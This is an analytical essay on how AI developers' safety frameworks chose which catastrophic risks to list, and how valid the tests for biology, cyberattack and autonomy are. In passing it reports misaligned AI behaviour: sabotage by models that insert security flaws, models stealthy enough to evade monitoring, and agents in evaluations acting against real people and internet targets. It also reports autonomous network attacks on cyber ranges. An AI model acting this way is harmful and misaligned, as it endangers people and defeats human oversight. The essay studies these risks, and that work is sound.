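OpenAI's beta framework shows an ambition to measure risks, but this doesn't mean OpenAI chose the risks because it could measure them. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and included a scorecard that the Federation of American Scientists describes as a mock evaluation with hypothetical results.

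In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz mentions a biologist who dismissed the proposed evaluation process for CBRN weapons as nonsense. Mowshowitz thought this a bit harsh, because he did not believe OpenAI had intended to publish a procedure people could already run. He also quotes OpenAI's aim of moving the discussion of risks "beyond hypothetical scenarios to concrete measurements". OpenAI had this aim for all four of its categories, so the aim cannot explain why OpenAI chose those four.

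Expectations about what could be tested can explain a list of risks only if the people who wrote it considered some severe risks, doubted that anyone could test for them, and left them out for that reason. Shevlane and colleagues did this with structural risks.

### What became of the nine capabilities

Shevlane and colleagues' definition of extreme risk covers severe disruption of the social and political order as well as deaths and damage in dollars. One of their examples is "the widespread disempowerment of publics, governments, and other human-led organisations", so gradual disempowerment is severe enough to meet their definition. They still put structural risks out of scope, because these depend heavily on factors outside the model and so "model evaluation sheds less light on these risks". They can hardly have overlooked the idea of structural risk, since one of them, Allan Dafoe, had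 introduced it with Zwetsloot four years earlier.

This is the clearest case from before the frameworks of leaving out a risk because it is hard to test. The limit is also natural for a paper about model evaluation, and the paper describes the omitted risks as important. The exclusion would matter more if the companies had copied the list into their policies and forgotten why it left those risks out. That is plausible, since the paper has authors from all three companies, but none of the published policies confirms it.

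The nine capabilities had quite different fates:

| Capability | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Listed by Anthropic and OpenAI in 2023 |
| Weapons acquisition | Listed by both in 2023, as CBRN weapons |
| Self-proliferation | Listed by both in 2023; both later gave it less weight |
| AI development | Part of OpenAI's autonomy category in 2023; a separate threshold at Anthropic from October 2024 |
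| Persuasion and manipulation | An OpenAI category from 2023 until 2025 |
| Deception | Part of OpenAI's persuasion category; in Executive Order 14110 as a way to evade control |
| Long-horizon planning | No category of its own |
| Situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and of whether it is in a test) | No category of its own |
| Political strategy | No category of its own |

Long-horizon planning and situational awareness do little harm by themselves and matter mainly because they make other capabilities more dangerous. A developer that tests for autonomy is likely to test for planning in the process.

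Political strategy is more puzzling, because Shevlane and colleagues describe it as a danger in its own right. By this they mean the social modelling and planning needed to gain and use political influence among many actors. They suggest that a high score in forecasting competitions on global affairs or political negotiations would be a sign of it. In 2023, a developer could have run such a competition more easily than it could have tested whether a model helps someone assemble a biological weapon. If developers had wanted only risks they could expect to test, political strategy should have been a reasonable candidate.

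One answer is that forecasting is a poor test of political power, because someone can predict elections well without being able to win one. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, similarly contrasts cyber operations with political influence. Attackers carry out cyber operations entirely online, and coding skills are relatively easy to validate. Political influence also requires an audience and access to platforms, which a model does not supply.

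But the same guide makes this point about biology, where a model can give sophisticated laboratory advice but cannot provide the materials or do the physical experiments. Biological weapons are on the lists despite this dependence on things outside the model, so the dependence cannot be the whole reason political strategy is missing.

Companies may have a simpler reason not to restrict help with political strategy. Campaigners, lobbyists and diplomats all have legitimate uses for it, and a company that restricted it would have to decide whose politics to assist. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a forum post, shows a similar reluctance. It recommends tests for cyberattack, biological threats and perhaps manipulation, but makes an exception for influence on political opinions.

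Part of political strategy survived for a while in OpenAI's persuasion category. OpenAI set the "High" level at content as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", which it thought could dramatically affect elections. Mowshowitz found the persuasion thresholds far too vague, though he was confident that people could put together a good set of tests. He also proposed a category for a model's general ability and economic value. He worried that competition would pressure people to hand over their decisions to a sufficiently useful model, which is close to gradual disempowerment, and he wanted some measure of that pressure. So as soon as the beta framework appeared, at least one reader suggested adding and measuring a partly structural category.

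### Other places the list could have come from

Existing law is one possible source, since international treaties had banned biological and chemical weapons long before anyone built a language model.

National security concern is another possible explanation for the categories. Executive Order 14110 defined dangerous models by their risk to security, the economy and public health, and CNAS (2023) described the three examples in the definition as potential national security risks. Biden also warned at the start of the order that irresponsible use of AI could "displace and disempower workers", but the examples don't include this. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, but developers kept testing models for weapons and cyberattack risks.

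Earlier threat models may have mattered too, because Anthropic loosely based its safety levels on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials.

Companies could have favoured a short list of dangers that they can reduce with their own safeguards, out of self-interest. The Federation of American Scientists supports the frameworks overall, but warns that companies could use them to appear safety-conscious and so weaken the case for regulation.

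### Evidence that would decide between the readings

Weapons and cyberattack were on the lists of catastrophic risks before public benchmarks for them existed, so those benchmarks cannot have caused their inclusion. This argument fails for autonomy, and it is uncertain for biology because of Anthropic's private work.

The other reading is that the people who wrote the lists chose risks they expected to be able to test. The dates are consistent with this, and Anthropic's statement supports it for one company. But the dates would look the same if those people had simply been worried about weapons, because they would have started building tests for weapons soon after writing the lists.

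Drafts and meeting notes from the middle of 2023 would be the best evidence. If they showed that a company dropped a proposed severe risk because nobody could think of a test for it, that would support the expectation reading much more strongly than a sentence in a finished policy. If the earliest drafts already listed weapons, cyberattack and autonomy, and only later drafts discussed tests, the categories probably came from somewhere else. Interviews with the several people who worked on both the research and the policies could also help, though by now they may remember the reasons their companies later published instead of the original ones.

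Developers' responses to new tests are also informative. If measurability is the main obstacle, a credible test for an unlisted severe risk should lead some developers to list that risk within a few years. In the case of AI research, though, the concern is clearly older than the benchmark. Anthropic (2024) gave it a threshold in the same year that METR released RE-Bench, but Shevlane and colleagues had listed it in May 2023, and that September Anthropic included it in an early guess at the safety level two steps above its models of the time.

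## Measurable risks left out and unmeasured risks let in

If measurability decided which risks developers listed, their lists should include severe risks that have good tests and omit severe risks that don't. Several risks do not follow this pattern. Companies also disagree about some of them. These disagreements are useful evidence because tests can explain them only if one company has tests that the other lacks, and much of the research on testing is public.

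### Persuasion

OpenAI rated its models on persuasion under the beta framework, but removed the category from the framework entirely in April 2025. A lack of tests would not have required this, because OpenAI could have moved persuasion to the Research Categories, which are partly for risks that nobody can rigorously measure yet. It said that the framework covers only risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion did not fit the criteria. It also said that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole, and pointed to its support for state bills in Florida and California on labelling where AI content comes from.

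Severe harm is the only criterion OpenAI named when it explained the decision. But "criteria" is plural, so persuasion may have failed on measurability too. OpenAI also described its tracked categories as areas with "mature evaluations" when it announced the change, which could hint at the same thing.

Researchers could already measure persuasion by then. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that a 2023 meta-analysis found early AI systems no more persuasive than people on average. Their own four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, tested AI against much stronger human opponents.

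In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions, using a 100-point scale. They then chatted by text with an AI model or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and nobody told them which it was. Afterwards they rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Across all four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations.

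The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard, since most groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the policy positions themselves and spent about eight hours of paid time preparing. AI still beat every group:

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
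|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This did not improve their results to a statistically significant degree. The AI's replies normally averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it lost its lead and did no better than the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion well, and inaccurate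 claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

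A developer could therefore set a persuasion threshold, such as the point at which a model out-persuades champion debaters, and the models in this study would exceed it. It is much less clear that crossing this threshold would indicate severe harm. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect an effect on donations. They also note that digital content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is. Nobody can measure that reach by testing a model before release. OpenAI's measurability criterion requires tests that closely track severe harm, so persuasion might fail it even though the ability is easy to test.

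The paper also discusses a danger its experiments could not measure. If rival campaigns use the same company's models, the company could affect the outcome by deciding which positions the models will argue for. Equal access to the models would not prevent this.

A manipulated election might not kill anyone and has no obvious monetary cost, so OpenAI's severity criterion may itself favour harms that people can count. That is different from the measurability explanation, which is about capability thresholds and benchmarks. OpenAI dropped persuasion even though it had a threshold and tests for it.

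### Harmful manipulation

Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later, when *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a Critical Capability Level, the company's term for a capability threshold, for harmful manipulation. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, systematically and substantially enough that one could reasonably expect additional harm "at severe scale".

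Google DeepMind said the threshold built on its own research into how generative AI manipulates people, and that it would keep investing to understand and measure the risk better. It therefore had some basis for a test but did not consider the measurement problem solved. The filter version of the measurability explanation is compatible with this, because the company may have listed manipulation once its research made a test look feasible.

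The filter version explains the contrast between the two companies less well. OpenAI had rated its own models on persuasion and could read the same published studies, so Google DeepMind was probably not the only one able to test for the risk. A simpler explanation is that the companies judged severity differently. Flynn and colleagues define the risk as manipulation that leads to severe harm, whereas OpenAI was deciding about persuasion in general. OpenAI also abolished its "low" and "medium" risk levels in the same revision, so it had less use for a category it did not expect to cause severe harm.

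The European Union's Code of Practice lists harmful manipulation alongside CBRN weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. It takes its concept of systemic risk from the AI Act. Under the Act, a systemic risk is specific to the most capable models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition does not require a risk to be measurable, and it seems broad enough to include gradual disempowerment, although that is not one of the Code's four listed risks.

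A year after dropping persuasion, OpenAI covered manipulation again in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which it wrote to meet its legal obligations. The framework defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including election interference and campaigns that undermine democratic processes. It includes three tiers of model capability, with examples, for each of the other three risks on the EU list, but no tiers for manipulation, only a short statement that the approach "remains exploratory" and may change substantially.

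OpenAI gives two reasons for this. First, the risk area is new and OpenAI's method for assessing it is still at an early stage. Second, monitoring after release may deal with many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, better than testing beforehand. The second reason would apply even if OpenAI had an excellent test, because a company that expects to catch influence operations through monitoring has less need to know in advance how persuasive a model is.

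So manipulation is on OpenAI's legal list without a settled test. The Code requires measurable tiers for the risks it names, but a company cannot remove a risk from the Code even if it has not yet worked out the tiers. In a voluntary framework, a company can remove such a risk, and OpenAI's Research Categories are designed for this.

### Nuclear weapons

The filter version is strongest for nuclear weapons. They can clearly kill thousands of people, yet in April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from its tracked list to its Research Categories. OpenAI said nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context", because building a working weapon takes substantial, classified expertise and the law controls the information and equipment. It planned to consult US national security officials on how to assess the risk.

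Here OpenAI comes close to saying that a severe risk lost its place because the company could not test for it. But OpenAI also mentioned physical barriers, such as the need for fissile material and specialised equipment. If those barriers stop almost everyone, advice from a model adds little danger however good it is, and nuclear weapons would rank below biological ones even if OpenAI had a perfect test. OpenAI does not say how much weight it gave each reason.

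Chemical weapons complicate the case. OpenAI still tracks them, in a joint category with biological weapons, but it gives priority to biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses the results as indicators for the whole category. A chemist might want different help than a virologist would, so these tests measure chemical risk only indirectly. OpenAI accepted a substitute test for chemical weapons but presumably had none it trusted for nuclear weapons.

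Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy also covered all four kinds of CBRN weapon, but version 3.4 sets weapons thresholds only for chemical and biological ones and gives no reason for the change. OpenAI's governance framework has a CBRN category, as the EU Code requires, but that category's two higher tiers refer only to biological and chemical threats. A risk can therefore be listed without any threshold applying to it. OpenAI's framework repeats the explanation about classified information almost word for word.

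Whether nuclear risk can be measured may depend on who measures it. A company cannot legally compare a model's answers with real weapons designs by itself, but a government laboratory with cleared staff could. Government testing could therefore remove some of the obstacle, which is access to information. No equivalent institution has a secret but reliable test for gradual disempowerment.

### Autonomy and sabotage

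OpenAI's beta framework had one category for autonomy, which the 2025 revision divided into three. AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category, while long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became Research Categories. A model with long-range autonomy could carry out something like a major cyberattack from start to finish without human direction.

OpenAI said the threat models for the two demoted risks were not mature enough. Its measurability criterion requires tests that track severe harm, so it could count a well-tested ability as unmeasurable. Replication was the risk with the most developed tests in 2023, but testers may be able to establish that a model can copy itself to another machine without anyone knowing how that would lead to thousands of deaths. Its demotion therefore does not rule out that measurability was decisive.

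Self-improvement stayed on the tracked list because OpenAI considered the risk plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. OpenAI cited its separate evaluations for this capability as a reason for making it a separate category, rather than for tracking it. The thresholds are based on a model's effect on AI development rather than on simple test scores. A model reaches "High" if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. One way to reach "Critical" is for AI to produce a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, sustained over several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, meaning it would find out that a model had crossed the threshold only after months of acceleration.

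Anthropic has a similar threshold for AI research. One way to meet it is for overall AI progress to run at twice the fastest sustained rate seen without significant help from AI. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold total increase. At double the rate, two years of progress would fit into one, and the increase would be 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, caused much of the acceleration. It says it may make sense to add "easier-to-measure" thresholds at an earlier stage.

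This threshold depends on a trend across several generations of models and on a judgement about what caused it. Researchers would face the same two difficulties if they tried to measure how far AI was reducing people's influence over the economy. Anthropic is in a better position because it can observe its own research closely and the change it is looking for would be fast. Still, it listed the risk without requiring a clean pre-release test.

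Anthropic has also kept automated research as a risk category even as its tests stop working. In its February 2026 *Risk Report* (2026), the first of its regular assessments under the new policy, Anthropic mentioned that its methods for assessing automated research were saturating. A test is saturated when models do so well on it that it no longer separates a safe level of ability from a dangerous one. By August the best task-based tests had saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the personal blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence. A strict measurability filter would drop a risk once its tests saturated, but Anthropic seems to have treated the loss of its tests as a reason for more uncertainty.

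Sabotage is another listed risk that is hard to test for. An AI system that a company or government relies on heavily could interfere with the organisation's work in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. In the February report, Anthropic prioritises forms of sabotage that could increase the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more, a change in probability that nobody can measure. It gives two reasons for making sabotage a priority, neither of which concerns tests: the potential impact is close to that of the worst risks it considers, and working on sabotage gives it early experience with problems it will face later.

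Anthropic is thus prepared to count indirect harm, at least when one AI system causes it, although its 2023 policy excluded such harm. A model that corrupts safety research causes no deaths at the time, but it may allow a more dangerous successor through. Gradual disempowerment also happens through intermediate steps, but these involve many systems and many people acting within the law.

OpenAI's tiers for loss of control show that a listed risk can be far from having a usable test. In the governance framework, OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. The top tier includes models so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably detect whether they are evading human control. A model that testers can reliably catch does not meet this description, so they would need indirect evidence that a model does, such as how often it gets past monitors in staged exercises.

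### Cyberattack in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's first policy named cyber threats, but version 3.4 of the policy has no threshold for them. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Yet developers have extensive tests for cyberattack capabilities, and OpenAI sets two thresholds for them.

Anthropic runs such tests and acts on the results, but it did not set a threshold for cyber capability. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic concluded from its evaluations before releasing Mythos 5 that the model was a meaningful advance in offensive cyber capability. It held the model back from general release until stronger safeguards were ready, and then gave only invited users access to the version with fewer restrictions. In the blog's interpretation, cyber capability was the biggest cause of changes in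 the August Risk Report, even though the report has no cyber chapter or cyber rating.

The policy does not explain the omission. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), calls it odd and mentions an argument that cyberattack is not catastrophic enough on its own. This is not a statement by Anthropic, but the argument would fit the company's current definition of catastrophic risk, which refers to existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. An attack that cost $300 billion would count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition but might not destabilise the world in Anthropic's sense.

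Anthropic may also think it covers the worst cyber scenarios elsewhere. Its sabotage threat model includes AI systems that insert security flaws into an organisation's code and exploit them. In August it raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", mainly because, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, models had taken harmful actions against real targets on the internet. Cyber ability therefore contributed to the rating for a different risk. This coverage would reduce the need for a separate cyber threshold for cases where the AI acts by itself, but not for cases where a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital.

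If severity is the reason, the cyberattack case counts against the claim that developers listed everything they could test, but not against the filter version, in which a risk must be severe as well as measurable. The case also shows that two leading developers can have access to similar tests for a risk and reach opposite decisions about a threshold.

### The cases compared

Discrimination is a simpler example of a measurable risk that developers usually leave out. BBQ, a public benchmark that tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes when answering questions, is older than any frontier AI framework. A biased model used by thousands of employers could do a great deal of harm, but it would probably not cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People and older software already discriminate, so the harm may not be net new. These reasons are enough to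 explain the omission, and better benchmarks would not change them.

The table uses OpenAI's definition of severe harm unless it names another.

| Risk | Is a capability test available? | Does it meet the severity definition? | Who lists it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes for OpenAI; perhaps not under Anthropic's definition | OpenAI, EU Code; no threshold at Anthropic |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Yes, but its link to severe harm is weak | No for OpenAI; yes for the severe cases Google DeepMind covers | Google DeepMind, EU Code; OpenAI only in its governance framework |
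| Nuclear weapons | Only partly, outside classified settings | Yes | EU Code, within CBRN; an OpenAI Research Category; no threshold at Anthropic |
| Chemical weapons | At OpenAI, mainly through biological tests | Yes | OpenAI, Anthropic, EU Code |
| AI self-improvement | Partly; some thresholds depend on later trends | Yes, mostly by speeding up other risks | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Autonomous replication | Yes, since 2023 | Possibly; OpenAI considers the threat model immature | An OpenAI Research Category |
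| Sabotage by misaligned AI | Partly | Yes, by making a later catastrophe more likely | Anthropic |
| Discrimination | Yes | No | A minority of developers |
| Gradual disempowerment | No accepted test | Disputed | None of these companies; not named in the EU Code's list of four |

Whether a risk can be tested (second column) is a poor guide to whether companies list it (fourth column). Cyberattack, persuasion and replication all have tests, but each is missing from at least one major list. Self-improvement and sabotage have thresholds even though the available tests measure them only in part. Severity is a somewhat better guide, because no company lists a risk that it considers minor. But the companies define severity themselves, so the severity column partly reflects decisions they had already made.

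Nine rows are too few for statistical analysis, and the entries involve judgement. Several would change if a test counted as available only when it predicted severe harm. Persuasion and replication would then have no adequate test, which would fit the filter version better. But self-improvement and sabotage would be harder to explain, and biological weapons might no longer count as measurable.

### Gradual disempowerment against OpenAI's five criteria

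Gradual disempowerment has no accepted test, so its absence from the list, taken alone, looks like good evidence that measurability decided which risks counted. Checking it against OpenAI's criteria can show whether it would have been left off for another reason.

OpenAI requires a plausible causal pathway to severe harm, enabled by frontier AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe one, gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces human labour, governments stop depending on taxes from wages, and citizens lose much of their influence over the state. Every stage depends on decisions by firms, voters and officials, who could change course, for example by taxing the owners of AI systems, but OpenAI does not require the pathway to be probable. It included self-improvement because, it said, a rapid acceleration could have severe consequences that are hard to predict. Kulveit and colleagues describe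 the consequences of gradual disempowerment in more detail than that, so it should meet the requirement, although some people at OpenAI might reasonably find the account unconvincing.

Measurability is the hardest criterion for gradual disempowerment to meet. A company can test whether a model does the work of an accountant or a civil servant, and a high score would be relevant. But two countries could adopt the same model equally quickly, and one might tax the resulting profits and give every citizen a share, while the other lets a few firms keep them and relies on those firms for revenue. The model's score would be the same in both countries, though only the second is on the path that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A test that cannot distinguish these outcomes does not closely track the harm. OpenAI would need a quite different test, and no developer has yet shown that such a test is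 possible before a model's release.

OpenAI's severity figures could include or exclude gradual disempowerment, depending on how one counts losses. Loss of political influence is not a death, an injury or an economic loss, but lower wages are easier to count. In an economy producing $30 trillion a year, roughly the size of the United States, a fall of one percentage point in labour's share of income would cost workers $300 billion a year, which is within OpenAI's range of hundreds of billions. But the money would go to the owners of capital, and total output might well increase, so an economist could call it a transfer and record no damage. OpenAI does not say whether gains to one group cancel losses to another.

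The governance framework has lower thresholds, but they do little to cover gradual disempowerment. The framework includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses "arising from a single incident", and gradual disempowerment has no single incident. It could eventually kill people, if a government that no longer needed its citizens stopped funding hospitals, but those deaths would be difficult to attribute to a particular model.

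Whether the harm is net new is also debatable, but gradual disempowerment probably meets this criterion. Even without AI, oil-rich states have shown that a government can neglect its people when it does not rely on their work. AI could create the same situation on a larger scale, in countries with no oil and in most industries at once. OpenAI counts an outcome as new if existing tools cannot produce it at the same scale or cost. Biological weapons existed long before AI but qualify in a similar way, because OpenAI is concerned about who could build them with AI's help.

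A harm this slow meets the last criterion only if it is irremediable. Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses of influence reinforce each other, which would make them difficult to reverse. OpenAI accepted self-improvement because it was "potentially" irremediable, and gradual disempowerment would arguably meet that standard too. Read strictly, the criterion concerns whether a harm can be remedied after it occurs, so the years people would have to respond beforehand should not matter. In practice they probably do, because a company has little reason to delay a product now over a problem that voters and governments may solve later.

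The risk clearly fails the measurability criterion, and there are serious doubts about whether it meets the severity and speed criteria. Since a risk must meet all five criteria, either doubt could be enough to exclude it.

Even if someone published a convincing test, OpenAI could still say that the harm falls outside its definition of severity, as it said about persuasion, for which tests already existed. It could also argue that monitoring or legislation would work better than restrictions before release.

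Anthropic's omission is harder to explain this way, because its broader definition of catastrophic risk leaves room for gradual disempowerment and the company has listed risks that it admits are difficult to measure. In February it called the development of novel chemical and biological weapons "inherently uncertain" as a threat model, but included it anyway. The obstacle may be the form of the thresholds, since all four describe something that particular AI systems do or help someone do. Gradual disempowerment does not fit that form, whether or not it can be measured, because it is a process spread across thousands of firms and many models.

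## How well tests measure the listed risks

If measurability decided which risks were listed, the tests for those risks should also have construct validity, meaning that models with higher scores are more dangerous. Results from 2026 allow a fairly direct check of this for biology, cyberattack and autonomy.

### From a score to a harm

A company that uses a benchmark to judge the risk of a catastrophe has to infer that the model's score reflects a certain ability, that this ability would give an attacker uplift, and that the uplift makes an attack more likely.

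Any of these inferences can fail. A model may score well because the answers were in its training data. A model with real expertise may be of little use to someone who can't tell which of its answers are wrong. A large uplift adds little risk if hardly anyone tries to cause the harm, or if those who try fail for some other reason.

The expected number of successful attacks in a year is the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds without a model, times the uplift (here, the ratio of the success rate with a model to the rate without one). Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 50 attempts a year and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without a model. One attack would then succeed every 200 years on average, and a model that doubled the success rate would shorten this to 100 years. But if the chance without a model were really 1 in 1,000, the figures would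 be 20 years and 10. A tenfold error in this chance, which nobody knows, changes the estimate more than the doubling that a trial might detect. The number of attempts could also change, because people who would never have tried alone might try with a model's help.

For biology, researchers have measured, at least roughly, both what models can do and how much they help human attackers. For cyberattack, they have good measurements of ability, including some from simulations of whole attacks, but little public evidence on how much models help human attackers. When an AI system acts by itself, there is no attacker to help, so testers must instead infer whether it could and would do the same thing outside the test. For all three risks, the probability of a catastrophe is an assumption or an expert's judgement.

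### Biology

By 2025, leading models were outperforming experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether this expertise helps beginners in a real laboratory.

The study divided 153 people from around Boston into two groups. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols, and staff assessed their samples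 without knowing which group each came from.

Only four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be chance (P = 0.759).

The models may still have helped somewhat. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group (P = 0.059). The group with models also had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models could have moderately reduced the success rate or more than doubled it, though a benefit is more likely than not.

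The main result cannot rule out a substantial uplift, because the trial was too small. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to finish. With the completion rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The pooled estimate makes better use of the data, but it depends on a statistical model that the researchers chose afterwards, and its interval still includes zero effect.

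Neither figure is strong evidence about the models of late 2026. GPT-5 became available only partway through the trial, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate for frontier models. The models of 2025 often gave participants wrong sequences and reagents for molecular cloning, and newer tools built for biology make fewer errors of this kind. Participants had four hours of training, and 40% never uploaded an image for analysis, so a determined attacker might learn to use models better than they did. On the other hand, participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so even someone who completed every task would have had more to do before having a weapon.

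Still, the trial gives reason to be cautious about benchmarks. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmark questions, which experts write in technical language, favour users who can recognise a bad answer and ask a good follow-up. Novices often can't do either. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

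The trial compared people who had models with people who had none, so it doesn't show that the benchmarks are useless. A benchmark might overstate the uplift from every model and still rank the models correctly. To find out whether higher scores predict more uplift, researchers would have to give different groups models with different scores and compare the results.

Anthropic had a similar problem applying its own biology threshold. In February 2026, it wrote that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests was not a strong argument that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the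 time such studies ended.

Anthropic also found preset capability levels in general to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it, so it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies, but it says its own uncertainty made that case weak.

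The words "than we anticipated" suggest that Anthropic expected clearer answers when it wrote its first policy in 2023. It had already called some of these evaluations "fundamentally difficult", so it probably expected the tests to be hard to build but underestimated how hard their results would be to interpret.

### Cyberattack

Tests of cyberattacks can come much closer to the real harm, because testers can build a computer network and let a model attack it. If the model completes the attack alone, testers don't have to infer from a quiz what it might contribute to one.

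The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' cyber capabilities on simulated networks called cyber ranges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports results on The Last Ones, a range that simulates a company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which concerns industrial control systems.

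A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had completed both ranges. AISI then built harder ones. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) covers the hardest so far, a network with stronger security and no route that its designers had deliberately left open.

| Range | Model | Completed runs |
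|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (April) | Claude Opus 4.6 | None; average of 16 of 32 steps |
| The Last Ones (April) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10; average of 22 of 32 steps |
| The Last Ones (May) | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones (May) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (May) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (December) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
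| Zero Energy (December) | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11, plus one run that a technical fault cut short |
| Zero Energy (December) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Mathur reports the run counts for Zero Energy in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Each model had ten runs, so the gap between three completions and six could easily be luck. Zero Energy does separate models that differ in ability, though, because the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models is too large to easily be luck.

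It is harder to say whether these tests predict real attacks. The Last Ones had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Zero Energy added automated protection on its machines but had no security team to respond, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Its network was also small, had no real users and did not use cloud services, which most organisations rely on. A set-up error let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended. These differences probably made the test easier than a real attack.

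Other conditions may have made the test harder. AISI switched off the models' internet access, and it thinks that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could all improve the results. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the findings are "a floor, not a ceiling". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a caution from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that the findings do not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. This is compatible with AISI's view, which concerns what the models can do rather than what would happen to a real organisation with people watching its network.

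AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. It also tested them with their safeguards off, so the results apply to someone who has stolen a model or got around its restrictions. Cost would not be much of an obstacle for such a person, since Help Net Security puts the median cost of a successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra at $168.

Realistic tests have also become more dangerous, since a capable model can do more harm if it gets out of a simulation that closely matches the world. AISI used to give models internet access during some tests because a real attacker would have it. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after agents in one test acted against real people, then resumed most of its testing with tighter controls.

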